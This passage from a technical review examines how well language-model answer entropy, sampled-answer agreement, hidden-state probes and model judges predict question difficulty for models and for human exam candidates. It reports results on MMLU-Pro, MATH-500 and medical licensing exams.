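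Unlike answer entropy, Q-DAPS measures how evenly plausibility is spread over the wrong answers. If a model puts nearly all its probability on Beijing, its answer entropy is near zero, but its Q-DAPS score can still be high if it gives several other Chinese cities equal plausibility ratings. The rescaling also removes the overall level of plausibility. Without the Wikipedia adjustment, three wrong answers rated 90 each produce the same score as three rated 5 each, although the first question looks much easier to get wrong.

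Mozafari and colleagues mainly tested the Q-DAPS score against question difficulty for models in general. Ten models answered 2,000 questions from each of four collections, and three other models marked the answers by majority vote. Mozafari and colleagues grouped the questions by how many of the ten models got them right, then correlated that number with each group's average Q-DAPS score. The Spearman correlations were −0.96 on Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google), −0.90 on MuSiQue, −0.88 on TriviaQA and −0.62 on QASC. The correlations should be negative, since fewer models should answer harder questions correctly.

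These correlations look stronger than they would for individual questions because averaging removes the variation within each group. Even a small, steady trend can then produce a correlation close to −1. If the average score fell from 0.81 to 0.80 to 0.79 as more models succeeded, the correlation would be exactly −1, even if the scores within each group ranged from 0.5 to 1.

Mozafari and colleagues also split each collection at the median score and compared the ten models' average accuracy on the two halves. The gap, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation), was 0.75 to 1.09. The standard deviation here measures how much accuracy varies between models, not between questions, so a small gap in accuracy can produce a d that would usually count as large. For example, if the models' accuracies have a standard deviation of five percentage points,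 a five-point gap gives a d of 1. The figures are more useful for comparing methods on the same collections. Asking the same Llama model to rate difficulty from 0 to 100 gave a d of only 0.03 to 0.46, in line with the weak judge ratings on MMLU-Pro.

Q-DAPS normally needs the correct answer, although one advantage of an entropy score is that it can be computed without one. When Q-DAPS was run without the answer, d fell to between 0.51 and 0.83, still higher than for any alternative that Mozafari and colleagues tried. They also gave six people 240 of the questions in multiple-choice form, and all six did better on those that Q-DAPS had classified as easy.

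## Questions that need several steps of reasoning

Suppose a question gives the prices of three items, a discount and a tax rate, and asks which of ten totals is correct. A model that writes out its working may get the answer right every time. If it has to reply with one letter, it may spread its probability across many of the options, and its answer entropy will be high. The entropy could be just as high for a problem that the model can't solve with any amount of working. On questions like these, answer entropy measures how well the model can guess in a single pass, which may have little to do with how hard the question is once the model can reason.

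### What a single pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the one below. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) points out that a longer question makes this computation wider but not deeper. To go deeper, the model has to write a token and read it back in, which starts another pass. The paper proves that on some tasks, once the input is long enough, no transformer can exceed a certain accuracy without a chain of thought, however it was trained.

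In one test case, the model reads a list of rearrangements of five objects and has to work out the combined result, which is one of 60 possibilities. With a chain of thought, it can write down the running result after each step. He and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that learned to write a chain solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Models without a chain solved only short lists, though those with more layers could solve longer ones.

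A calibrated model that had to answer the long lists directly would spread its probability evenly over the 60 possible results. Its entropy would be 4.09 nats, the maximum, for every list, even though it could solve all of them by writing out the steps.

Nobody knows how well a model could do ordinary mathematics in a single pass. Erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the harder AIME competition. Part of this loss may occur because developers train these models to answer only after a chain of thought.

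Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured the gap differently. They forced 29 open models to answer directly by writing the opening of the answer for them and cutting them off after 16 tokens. They also asked the models to give only the final answer, but many wrote out their working anyway. On the MATH-500 questions where this produced a long answer, the models were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% on the same questions with a forced answer and 46.9% with chain of thought.

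Models therefore don't always give a bare answer when the prompt asks for one, and long answers are more common on hard questions. The odds of a long answer rose by 11% for every ten-percentage-point increase in other models' error rate on the question. Most of these questions had free-form answers, so long answers may be less common when the answer is a single letter.

### Results by amount of reasoning and education level

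Goncharov and colleagues collected judge ratings for MMLU-Pro. These ratings predicted errors poorly, but they can be used to check where entropy predicts errors well. Each cell gives the ROC AUC of entropy for direct answers, then the model's accuracy.

| Judge rating | Qwen 3B | Phi-4-mini | Phi-4 | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few reasoning steps | 0.72 / 42% | 0.78 / 48% | 0.82 / 64% | 0.79 / 59% |
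| Medium | 0.72 / 32% | 0.70 / 39% | 0.79 / 50% | 0.74 / 47% |
| Many reasoning steps | 0.64 / 27% | 0.59 / 33% | 0.69 / 41% | 0.64 / 39% |
| High school and easier | 0.73 / 35% | 0.76 / 38% | 0.81 / 50% | 0.75 / 48% |
| Undergraduate | 0.73 / 34% | 0.72 / 42% | 0.81 / 52% | 0.77 / 50% |
| Graduate | 0.66 / 28% | 0.64 / 35% | 0.74 / 50% | 0.71 / 46% |
| Postgraduate | 0.63 / 18% | 0.64 / 20% | 0.67 / 40% | 0.62 / 35% |

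Entropy predicted errors less well on questions with many reasoning steps for all four models. The AUC fell most for Phi-4-mini, from 0.78 to 0.59. Sychev and colleagues had earlier found smaller falls, of 0.05 to 0.10. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model they tested, the AUC was 0.79 on questions with few steps and 0.73 on those with many.

The mix of subjects could contribute to the fall of 0.13, but it probably doesn't account for it. According to the judge, about 90% of the engineering questions need complex reasoning, compared with about half of those in philosophy, yet Phi-4's AUCs in the two subjects were only 0.03 apart.

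Most of the decline across educational levels comes after the undergraduate questions. Lower accuracy can't explain the drop in Phi-4's AUC from 0.81 on high-school questions to 0.74 on graduate questions, because the model answered exactly half of each group correctly.

### Does the signal vanish in mathematics?

Sychev and colleagues base their claim that the link between entropy and errors "vanishes" in mathematics on Phi-4's AUC of 0.55. The large Qwen model reached 0.73 in the same test. Even 0.55 is about three standard errors above chance, and it is only slightly below Phi-4's overall AUC of 0.58 in that run.

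In the later measurements by Goncharov and colleagues, the mathematics AUC was 0.73 for Phi-4, 0.69 for both Qwen 3B and Mistral, and 0.65 for Phi-4-mini. The gap between biology and mathematics for Phi-4 was nearly the same in both papers, at 0.18 in the first and 0.17 in the second. The evidence supports the claim that the signal is weaker in mathematics, but not that it is absent.

Answer entropy should give some signal of difficulty on mathematics questions, because they vary in how much work they need. Some may ask for a definition or include several options that are obviously too large. A model can answer these in one pass, so it should be both more confident and more accurate on them than on questions that need a long calculation.

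### The ceiling set by lucky guesses

Models also have low accuracy on mathematics, and low accuracy alone reduces the AUC that any score can reach. Suppose a model knows the answers to 15% of a set of ten-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. It gets one in ten of those guesses right, which adds 8.5 percentage points and brings its accuracy to 23.5%. Lucky guesses then make up 36% of its right answers.

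Even a score that detects every guess perfectly can't tell the lucky ones from the wrong answers, so they earn only half credit. Its AUC is 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 0.82. For a model with accuracy a on questions with n options, the ceiling is

1 − (1 − a) / (2a(n − 1))

With ten options, the maximum AUC is 0.99 at 80% accuracy. Qwen 3B scored 24% in mathematics, which lowers the maximum to about 0.82, and its AUC was 0.69.

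A similar calculation can remove lucky guesses from a measured AUC. Let s be the share of right answers that are lucky guesses, which is (1 − a) / (a(n − 1)). If lucky guesses have the same range of entropies as wrong answers, then

measured AUC = (1 − s) × (AUC for known answers) + s × 0.5

Solving for the AUC for known answers shows how well entropy separates those answers from errors. The next table applies both formulas to the results for questions that need few and many reasoning steps, assuming every question has ten options.

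| Model | Ceiling, few steps | Ceiling, many steps | Measured fall in AUC | Fall without lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Lucky guesses account for very little of the fall, so entropy is less informative on questions with many steps. Their effect on the gap between subjects varies by model. For Qwen 3B, correcting for lucky guesses raises the AUC from 0.79 to 0.81 in biology and from 0.69 to 0.79 in mathematics, which closes most of the gap. For Phi-4, most of the gap remains after the correction, with an AUC of 0.91 in biology and 0.78 in mathematics.

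The correction is rough because models don't always guess at random from all the options. A model that has narrowed ten options down to two will guess right half the time, so it will get more answers right by luck than the formula assumes.

### Entropy after a chain of thought

An obvious remedy is to let the model reason first and then measure the entropy of the answer token. This may become the usual approach for the strongest models, since Ariel and colleagues note that three leading developers no longer allow reasoning to be switched off in their flagship models. Goncharov and colleagues tried this approach on two small models. As before, each cell gives the ROC AUC and the accuracy.

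| Questions | Qwen 3B, direct | Qwen 3B, after reasoning | Phi-4-mini, direct | Phi-4-mini, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 / 33% | 0.68 / 41% | 0.72 / 40% | 0.61 / 43% |
| Biology | 0.79 / 59% | 0.77 / 56% | 0.85 / 67% | 0.65 / 48% |
| Mathematics | 0.69 / 24% | 0.73 / 51% | 0.65 / 27% | 0.63 / 58% |
| Many reasoning steps | 0.64 / 27% | 0.65 / 26% | 0.59 / 33% | 0.53 / 32% |

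Overall, both models became more accurate and their entropy became a worse predictor of errors. Mathematics was an exception for Qwen 3B, whose accuracy doubled while its AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.73. Its entropy probably didn't become more informative, though, because the model was now right about half the time and lucky guesses made up a smaller share of its right answers. With lucky guesses excluded both before and after, its AUC would have fallen from 0.79 to 0.76.

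The Phi-4-mini results need some caution. The model scored 19 percentage points lower in biology with reasoning than without it, which is odd and may point to a problem with that run.

The direct and reasoned columns also concern different errors, because each compares a model's entropy with mistakes made in the same format. Neither column measures whether the entropy of a model's direct answers predicts its mistakes after reasoning, which someone who plans to let the model reason would want to know.

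A plausible reason entropy gets worse is that once the chain of thought is finished, the model only has to state its conclusion, which it can do confidently whether or not the conclusion is correct. He et al. prove that when a chain of thought leads to the right answer, a single pass can read that answer from the finished chain.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this "implicit answer conditioning" and study it in models that answer questions about images. They use the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, the ratio for the average entropy of Qwen3-VL-8B's answer tokens fell from 0.41 to 0.17 when the model reasoned first, although accuracy rose from 64% to 70%. For a version trained to reason,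 the ratio was −0.06. The ratio fell less on MMMU-Pro-Vision, a set of expert-level questions, from 0.48 for direct answers to 0.38 with chain of thought and 0.40 for the reasoning version.

To test their explanation, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 responses to general-knowledge questions in which the chain mentioned the final answer. They hid every mention and recalculated the entropy of the same answers. The ratio rose from 0.07 to 0.33, compared with 0.14 when they hid random words instead and 0.48 when the model answered without reasoning. The stated answer therefore caused much of the decline, though the rest of the chain can also reveal the answer.

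Overconfidence after reasoning also occurs on questions without images. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally overconfident, and more so when they reasoned more deeply. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that the calibration error of token probabilities grew from 0.186 at the first step of a reasoning chain to 0.312 at the eighth.

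### Entropy over the whole response

Measuring entropy over the whole chain of reasoning, which might capture uncertainty that arises before the answer, worked less well than measuring it on a direct answer in tests by Goncharov and colleagues. The entropy of a direct answer had an AUC of 0.72 for both small models, Qwen 3B and Phi-4-mini. When the models reasoned first, the average token entropy had an AUC of 0.59 for both, and the highest token entropy had 0.63 for Qwen 3B and 0.60 for Phi-4-mini. Adding the highest entropy to that of the answer token gave 0.70 for Qwen 3B and 0.62 for Phi-4-mini.

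Results on mathematics alone are better. *REWIND* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.746 for the average token entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. That figure comes from 20 responses to each question, so it partly measures how well entropy separates good and bad attempts at the same problem. This is useful for choosing a response, but a difficulty score has to separate easy questions from hard ones.

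On 500 school word problems from GSM8K, *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found AUCs of 0.706 for average entropy and 0.724 for maximum entropy. Response length had a much higher AUC of 0.849, because wrong answers tended to come with longer working. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, average entropy was close to chance at 0.520.

Total entropy can be hard to separate from response length, since every extra token adds to it. When Goncharov and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a reasoning model's answer was right, it was correct 72.1% of the time using total entropy, 71.7% using length and 73.1% using both. Anyone who proposes an entropy measure for long responses should therefore compare it with a token count.

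Another difficulty is that many uncertain tokens have little to do with the problem. A model may give "So" and "Thus" similar probabilities even when the next number is already determined. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, examined the 20% of token positions with the highest entropy. In models trained on mathematics or on the output of reasoning models, the uncertainty at 26% to 41% of those positions came mainly from connecting words and formatting.

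Averaging entropy over a few neighbouring tokens reduces this noise. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that windows of 4 to 8 tokens identified the critical points in a chain of thought better than single tokens did. Windows of 16 to 32 tokens included too many tokens that the model was certain about.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Another option is to have the model solve the problem several times and compare its final answers. Suppose half of its chains conclude B and half conclude D, and after each chain the model gives its conclusion a probability of 0.99 and the other option 0.01. The answer entropy after any one chain is only 0.056 nats, but averaged over all the chains, B and D are equally likely, which gives 0.693 nats. As with different option orders, the difference of 0.637 nats measures disagreement, which a single chain can't reveal.

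In the MathVista test by Welch and colleagues, agreement among ten sampled answers became more useful as a measure of uncertainty with reasoning. Its prediction rejection ratio rose from 0.35 to 0.68, and reached 0.77 for the version of the model trained to reason.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) gives results by subject on MMLU-Pro for three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model). Agreement is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. Each model was also asked to state its confidence as a number, and the combined score is the average of agreement and stated confidence. The table shows the ROC AUC, averaged over the three models.

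| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 answer | Agreement, 8 answers | Combined, 2 answers | Combined, 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.855 | 0.887 |
| Chemistry | 0.780 | 0.781 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| Biology | 0.724 | 0.745 | 0.794 | 0.817 |
| History | 0.636 | 0.666 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Law | 0.574 | 0.668 | 0.654 | 0.681 |

With direct answers, errors were easier to predict in biology than in mathematics, but here the order is reversed. The models and scores are different, so the two sets of AUCs aren't directly comparable, but the reversal fits the idea that entropy predicts errors less well in mathematics when the model has only a single pass. Law had the lowest AUC with the combined score too, even though the models could reason at length, so its weak results for direct answers probably have a cause other than the single pass.

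Sampling several answers takes a lot of computation, because each needs its own chain of thought, and Del and colleagues let the models write up to 60,000 tokens per answer. Sampling two answers and combining their agreement with the model's stated confidence looks like the best compromise, since in mathematics this combined score did better than either measure alone did with eight answers.

Agreement ignores how the remaining answers are distributed, just as the top probability does for a single token. Eight answers that split 4–4 have the same agreement as eight that split 4–1–1–1–1, but their entropies are 0.693 and 1.386 nats. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (Yeom, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured difficulty by the entropy of 40 sampled answers. It tested three Qwen2.5 models and Gemma-3-4B on 7,500 problems from MATH, which have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. The average number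 of different answers increased with the level, and was higher when the models were wrong. These averages don't show how well entropy ranks individual problems within a level.

### Estimating difficulty from hidden states

To avoid most of the sampling, Yeom and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict the entropy of the 40 answers. The probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal vector for the last token of the question. Once trained, it needs only one pass through the model and no written answer. The predicted entropy rose with the level of the MATH-500 problems and was higher still for AIME. A single pass often can't solve a problem, but it may be enough to predict that the problem will be difficult.

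In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues trained a similar probe to predict the difficulty ratings in DeepMath, a collection of mostly advanced mathematics problems. They compared the probe with the entropy of the first token of the model's response. The figures for the probe and for entropy are Spearman correlations with the ratings. The last two columns give partial correlations, which remove the influence of other variables.

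| Model | Probe | First-token entropy | Probe, after removing entropy, prompt length and topic | Entropy, after removing the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.846 | 0.599 | 0.100 | 0.372 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.866 | 0.387 | 0.427 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.820 | 0.175 | 0.291 | −0.083 |

The models could write a full solution, so the first token might be "To" or "Let" instead of an answer. Its entropy therefore partly reflects how a model tends to begin a solution, which could explain why the correlations differ so much between models. For the same reason, the low correlations for DeepSeek and Llama aren't evidence against using the entropy of a forced answer to measure difficulty.

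The probe clearly did better, but it was trained on rated problems, whereas entropy needs no ratings. Some of the probe's advantage may come from recognising the topic. When Lee and colleagues controlled for entropy, prompt length and topic, the probe's partial correlation for Qwen was only 0.100. Entropy's was still 0.372 after they controlled for the probe. The probe was also weaker on unfamiliar problems. When they applied it to MATH-500 without retraining, its correlation with the difficulty levels was 0.467 for Qwen, 0.410 for Llama and 0.246 for DeepSeek.

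## Whether it predicts what people find hard

An exam board needs to know how many candidates will get a question wrong, preferably before any of them has seen it. Answer entropy can help only if the model is more uncertain about questions that people find harder.

### How exam boards measure difficulty

The simplest measure of how hard people find a question is the proportion correct. If 210 of 300 candidates answer a question correctly, its proportion correct is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.03. This figure depends on the candidates as well as the question, so a strong group makes every question look easier.

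The Rasch scale separates a question's difficulty from the candidates' ability. If all 300 candidates have an ability of 0 and 70% of them answer a question correctly, the Rasch formula gives the question a difficulty of −0.85. A group with an ability of 1 would get the same question right 86% of the time, but the question's difficulty would still be −0.85. Real candidates vary in ability, so an exam board estimates abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers.

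Both measures require people to answer new questions before those questions count toward a score. These trials can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, according to *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Xiong and colleagues add that a trial can expose questions that should stay secret. They also explain that even a rough prediction is useful when only a few candidates have answered a question, because combining it with their answers gives a more precise estimate of difficulty.

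Predicting difficulty from the wording alone has worked poorly. In a 2024 competition, 17 teams predicted the difficulty of 667 retired questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the same ones that Li and colleagues studied. The winner's predictions had a Spearman correlation of only 0.25 with real difficulty. One reason may be that the question writers follow guidelines against padding, misleading details and accidental clues, so hard and easy questions are worded similarly. A model that tries to answer the questions might pick up differences that their wording doesn't show.

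### Entropy and the spread of students' answers

Zotos and colleagues ran the first direct test in 2024. They used 451 unpublished questions from a biopsychology course at the University of Groningen and the share of students who chose each of the three options. The questions came from eight exams with an average of 268 students each, and 70.3% of the students' answers were correct.

Zotos and colleagues had four open models answer every question and compared each model's option entropy, averaged over all option orders before it was computed, with the entropy of the students' choices. The significant correlations were weak to moderate. They were higher for Llama 3 8B (76% correct) and Yi 34B (84%) than for the least accurate model, Mistral 7B (74%), and the most accurate, Llama 3 70B (90%). This suggests that a model of middling ability works best, but four models are too few to establish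 it, especially as Llama 3 8B was barely more accurate than Mistral 7B.

The entropy of students' choices is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If 85% of students choose the right answer and the others split 10% and 5% between two wrong ones, the entropy is 0.52 nats. It is the same if 85% choose one wrong answer and only 10% the right one, although that question is far harder. Questions of the second kind were probably rare in this course, where most students usually answered correctly.

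Zotos and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities with student choices for each answer option. For Mistral 7B, the correlation was 0.23 for the right answer, 0.19 for the more popular wrong answer and 0.13 for the less popular one. The other models' correlations across the full set of questions were also below 0.5.

A larger test gave a similar result. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, ran 30 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on 421 general-knowledge questions and 504 reading questions from Cambridge. Measures of model uncertainty, including entropy over the answer options and over the full vocabulary, generally had weak to moderate positive correlations with the spread of people's answers. The models came in pairs, one trained to follow instructions and one not, and instruction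 training weakened the match with people.

Opinion surveys gave higher correlations. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025) tested ten models on 2,998 questions, and in every model option entropy correlated with disagreement among respondents at 0.5 or above. Opinion questions have no right answer, so disagreement on them doesn't mean they are difficult. The number of options also varied, and more options allow higher entropy for both people and models, which could account for part of the correlation.

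### Combining the uncertainty of nine models

In *Are You Doubtful?* (2025), Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim used nine models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, instead of continuing to look for a single suitable one. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict difficulty from the models' uncertainty, using questions of known difficulty. For each model, the inputs were the average probability it gave the correct option and the share of option orders in which it chose that option.

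These inputs require the answer key, so they are not entropies. An exam board already has the key, and using it identifies confident mistakes that entropy cannot detect.

The table gives the root mean squared error of the predicted proportion correct on questions the forest hadn't seen. Lower is better. The text rows use whichever of two text encodings worked better.

| Information used | Biopsychology | USMLE | Cambridge reading |
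|---|---|---|---|
| None (always predict the average) | 0.167 | 0.311 | 0.183 |
| Text | 0.148 | 0.307 | 0.184 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.146 | 0.303 | 0.175 |
| Text and model uncertainty | 0.136 | 0.286 | 0.165 |

Uncertainty alone predicted difficulty slightly better than text alone on all three sets, and combining them worked better still. Compared with always predicting the average, the combination reduced the squared error by about a third in biopsychology, 19% in Cambridge reading and 15% on the USMLE. Most of the variation in difficulty therefore remained unexplained, even with nine models and hundreds of training questions.

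The larger models' confidence influenced the forest's predictions more on the USMLE questions than on the biopsychology questions. Zotos and colleagues conclude that, to be useful for predicting difficulty, a model must be able to answer the questions but not be completely confident about all of them.

### A comparison with professors

A weak prediction may still be useful if the alternative is a teacher's guess. In *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025) asked three professors to estimate what percentage of students would correctly answer each of 112 true/false questions. There were 59 questions from a course on neural networks and 53 from one on advanced machine learning. The professors knew the subject and had the answers, but hadn't taught either course. They saw one example with its true percentage and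 spent an average of two and a quarter hours on the task.

The first two columns below give Spearman correlations with the true percentages, and the last two give root mean squared errors.

| Method | Neural networks | Machine learning | Error, neural networks | Error, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor 1 | −0.014 | 0.062 | 0.336 | 0.357 |
| Professor 2 | −0.011 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.185 |
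| Professor 3 | 0.211 | 0.224 | 0.184 | 0.193 |
| Gemini 2.5, asked for an estimate | 0.283 | 0.345 | 0.192 | 0.165 |
| Support vector machine on model uncertainty | 0.811 | 0.582 | 0.148 | 0.107 |
| Always predict the average | – | – | 0.174 | 0.126 |

The support vector machine, another method that learns from examples, used the uncertainty of the same nine models as *Are You Doubtful?*. Its correlation was 0.811 on the neural-network questions and 0.582 on the machine-learning questions, but it was tested on only 12 and 11 questions, after training on 47 and 42. With samples that small, the 95% confidence interval for 0.811 is roughly 0.4 to 0.95, and the interval for 0.582 includes zero. Other methods given the same uncertainties did less well on the neural-network questions, with correlations of 0.678 for linear regression and 0.273 for a random forest.

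The comparison also favours the trained method, which learned from dozens of questions with known results, while the professors saw only one. All the professors had larger errors than they would have had by predicting the average success rate every time, but nobody had told them that average. This explains their low correlations less well, because ranking the questions doesn't require knowing the average. A professor who has taught the course and marked its exams might rank them better.

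### Thirteen models on two medical exams

Xiong and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on entropy itself. They used the 667 USMLE questions and 528 from the PANCE, the American licensing exam for physician assistants. Difficulty was the rescaled proportion of correct answers for the USMLE and a Rasch value for the PANCE. They split the USMLE set into 466 training and 201 test questions, and the PANCE set into 370 training and 158 test questions.

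Thirteen open models answered every question. Xiong and colleagues recorded four signals from each answer: whether it was correct, the probability of the correct option, the option entropy and the margin. The table gives absolute Spearman correlations with human difficulty on the training questions, so the smallest ones could have either sign.

| Model | Entropy, USMLE | Entropy, PANCE | Correct option, USMLE | Correct option, PANCE |
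|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.277 | 0.384 | 0.291 | 0.386 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.265 | 0.347 | 0.278 | 0.344 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.287 | 0.320 | 0.327 | 0.326 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.246 | 0.308 | 0.256 | 0.307 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.283 | 0.307 | 0.283 | 0.302 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.291 | 0.272 | 0.275 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.265 | 0.284 | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.143 | 0.156 | 0.224 | 0.273 |
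| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.093 | 0.121 | 0.180 | 0.165 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.001 | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.061 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.037 | 0.080 | 0.237 | 0.150 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.129 | 0.157 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.205 | 0.005 | 0.276 | 0.058 |

Entropy's highest correlations with difficulty were 0.287 on the USMLE and 0.384 on the PANCE. If both measures follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, entropy would identify the harder of two randomly chosen questions about 60% of the time on the USMLE and 63% on the PANCE. These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the best of 13 models. The standard errors are about 0.05, so the differences among the top seven models are mostly too small to matter.

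The entropies of the GPT-OSS and Nemotron models had an average correlation of only 0.08 on each exam, compared with 0.22 and 0.27 for the other nine models. GPT-OSS and Nemotron are reasoning models, and Xiong and colleagues measured their entropy after a short chain of thought. The low correlations fit the evidence that a finished chain of thought makes a model confident whether or not its conclusion is right.

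Entropy did nearly as well as the probability of the correct option for most of the other models, but not for Granite and Mistral 7B, two of the smaller ones. Entropy probably did worse for these two because they made confident mistakes, which the answer key would reveal. On the USMLE, the margin often did better where entropy was weak, and it doesn't need the key either. For Mistral Small, the margin reached 0.327, the same as the probability of the correct option.

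Xiong and colleagues also had six of the models judge difficulty directly. A judge saw two questions with their answers and decided which one more candidates would get wrong. Each question took part in at least 40 such comparisons, and each pair appeared in both orders. A Bradley–Terry model then turned the results into a scale. It gives every question a score d and sets the chance that question i beats question j as the harder one at

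1 / (1 + exp(−(dᵢ − dⱼ)))

This is the Rasch formula with a second question in place of the test-taker. The best judge, Gemma 4 31B, reached correlations of 0.424 on the USMLE and 0.439 on the PANCE, both higher than the correlation for any model's entropy. When it rated questions one at a time from 0 to 100, the correlations were 0.349 and 0.411. The failure of the judge ratings to predict models' errors on MMLU-Pro therefore doesn't show how well a capable judge can predict what people find hard.

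For the final test, Xiong and colleagues trained prediction models on different combinations of signals. Every combination included basic features such as question length and the number of options. The examinee signals were the best version of each of the four signals taken from the language models' answers. The table gives Spearman correlations on the test questions.

| Information used | USMLE | PANCE |
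|---|---|---|
| Basic features | 0.228 | 0.100 |
| Basic features and examinee signals | 0.379 | 0.403 |
| Basic features and pairwise judgments | 0.425 | 0.450 |
| Basic features, examinee signals and pairwise judgments | 0.447 | 0.480 |
| Rating by Claude Opus 5 | 0.443 | 0.488 |

Adding the examinee signals to the pairwise judgments raised the correlation by 0.022 on the USMLE and 0.030 on the PANCE. The 95% confidence intervals, −0.026 to 0.071 and −0.015 to 0.077, both include zero, so the gain could be due to chance. There is no test result for entropy alone. Two of the examinee signals need the answer key, so a score using only entropy would probably do somewhat worse than 0.379 and 0.403.

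Entropy's remaining advantage is that it takes less computation. The pairwise method took about 27,000 written comparisons for the USMLE, whereas entropy from one model takes 667 single-token answers. The gap could be smaller in practice, because most judges reached about 95% of their final correlation with 10 to 15 comparisons per question.

### When the model knows too much

A model that knows everything on a test has almost no entropy on any question, whether or not people find it hard. Under the Rasch formula, if question difficulties range from −2 to 2, a student with an ability of 0 will get the easiest question right 88% of the time and the hardest 12%. A model with an ability of 6 will get them right 99.97% and 98.2% of the time. If the model is calibrated and each question has two options, its entropy will rise only from 0.003 to 0.090 nats.

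The order is still correct, so the rank correlation could in principle be perfect. In practice, a slight preference for one label or a little uncertainty about formatting can easily outweigh such small differences in entropy. A model with an ability of −6 has the opposite problem. It guesses on nearly every question, so its entropy should be close to the maximum throughout.

Li and colleagues tested 21 models on the USMLE and found that more than 90% of the models could answer the same 75.6% of the questions. They fitted a Rasch scale to the models' right and wrong answers, and it had a correlation of only 0.134 with human difficulty. The correlation was higher for Cambridge reading (0.309) and for the reading and mathematics sections of the SAT, the American college admission test (0.304 and 0.386), where fewer questions were trivial for the models.

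A model's answer probabilities contain some information that is lost when its answers are only marked right or wrong. For Llama 3.1 70B on the PANCE, Xiong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.135 for correctness and 0.384 for entropy. A model that answers two questions correctly may still be less sure of the one that more people miss. This advantage should shrink as models improve, because their confidence on easy material moves closer to 100%. Zotos and colleagues expected their method to fail on primary-school exams for this reason.

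### Weaker models, mixed panels and simulated students

Using a weaker model helps only if its knowledge gaps resemble those of the test-takers. Mistral 7B's entropy barely predicted difficulty on either medical exam, while that of Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, predicted it nearly as well as the best model's.

There is some evidence that answer entropy predicts what people find hard. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) reports correlations of 0.28 to 0.37 between models' probabilities for wrong options and the shares of students who chose them. Even small models, when they answered wrongly, chose the students' most common wrong answer more than half the time.

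Moore and colleagues' findings suggest that a model without instruction training might also help. They predicted people's uncertainty better from the models' internal vectors than from output probabilities, but that required training on human answers.

Using a mixed panel removes the need to find one suitable model. Xiong and colleagues cite an earlier study that treated many different models as a class of students and fitted a difficulty scale to their answers. On questions from a database course, the scale had a correlation of 0.348 with difficulty for real students. But adding models to a panel can make its predictions worse. When Li and colleagues averaged models' difficulty ratings, starting with the best model, the correlation for SAT mathematics rose from 0.56 to 0.66 with 14 models and then fell. On the USMLE, it fell as soon as they added weaker models. Including a model like Mistral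 7B could similarly make averaged entropy a worse predictor. A trained predictor can give such a model little weight, but it must be trained on questions of known difficulty.

The most elaborate remedy is to have a model play students of different abilities. Acquaye and colleagues tried this with 631 mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests a representative sample of American students. For each question, they prompted a model to answer as each of 300 students, spread over four levels from "below basic" to "advanced". They then compared the share of right answers with the share among real students. The table gives the Pearson correlation for each grade, along with each model's accuracy when answering as itself.

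| Model | Own accuracy | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
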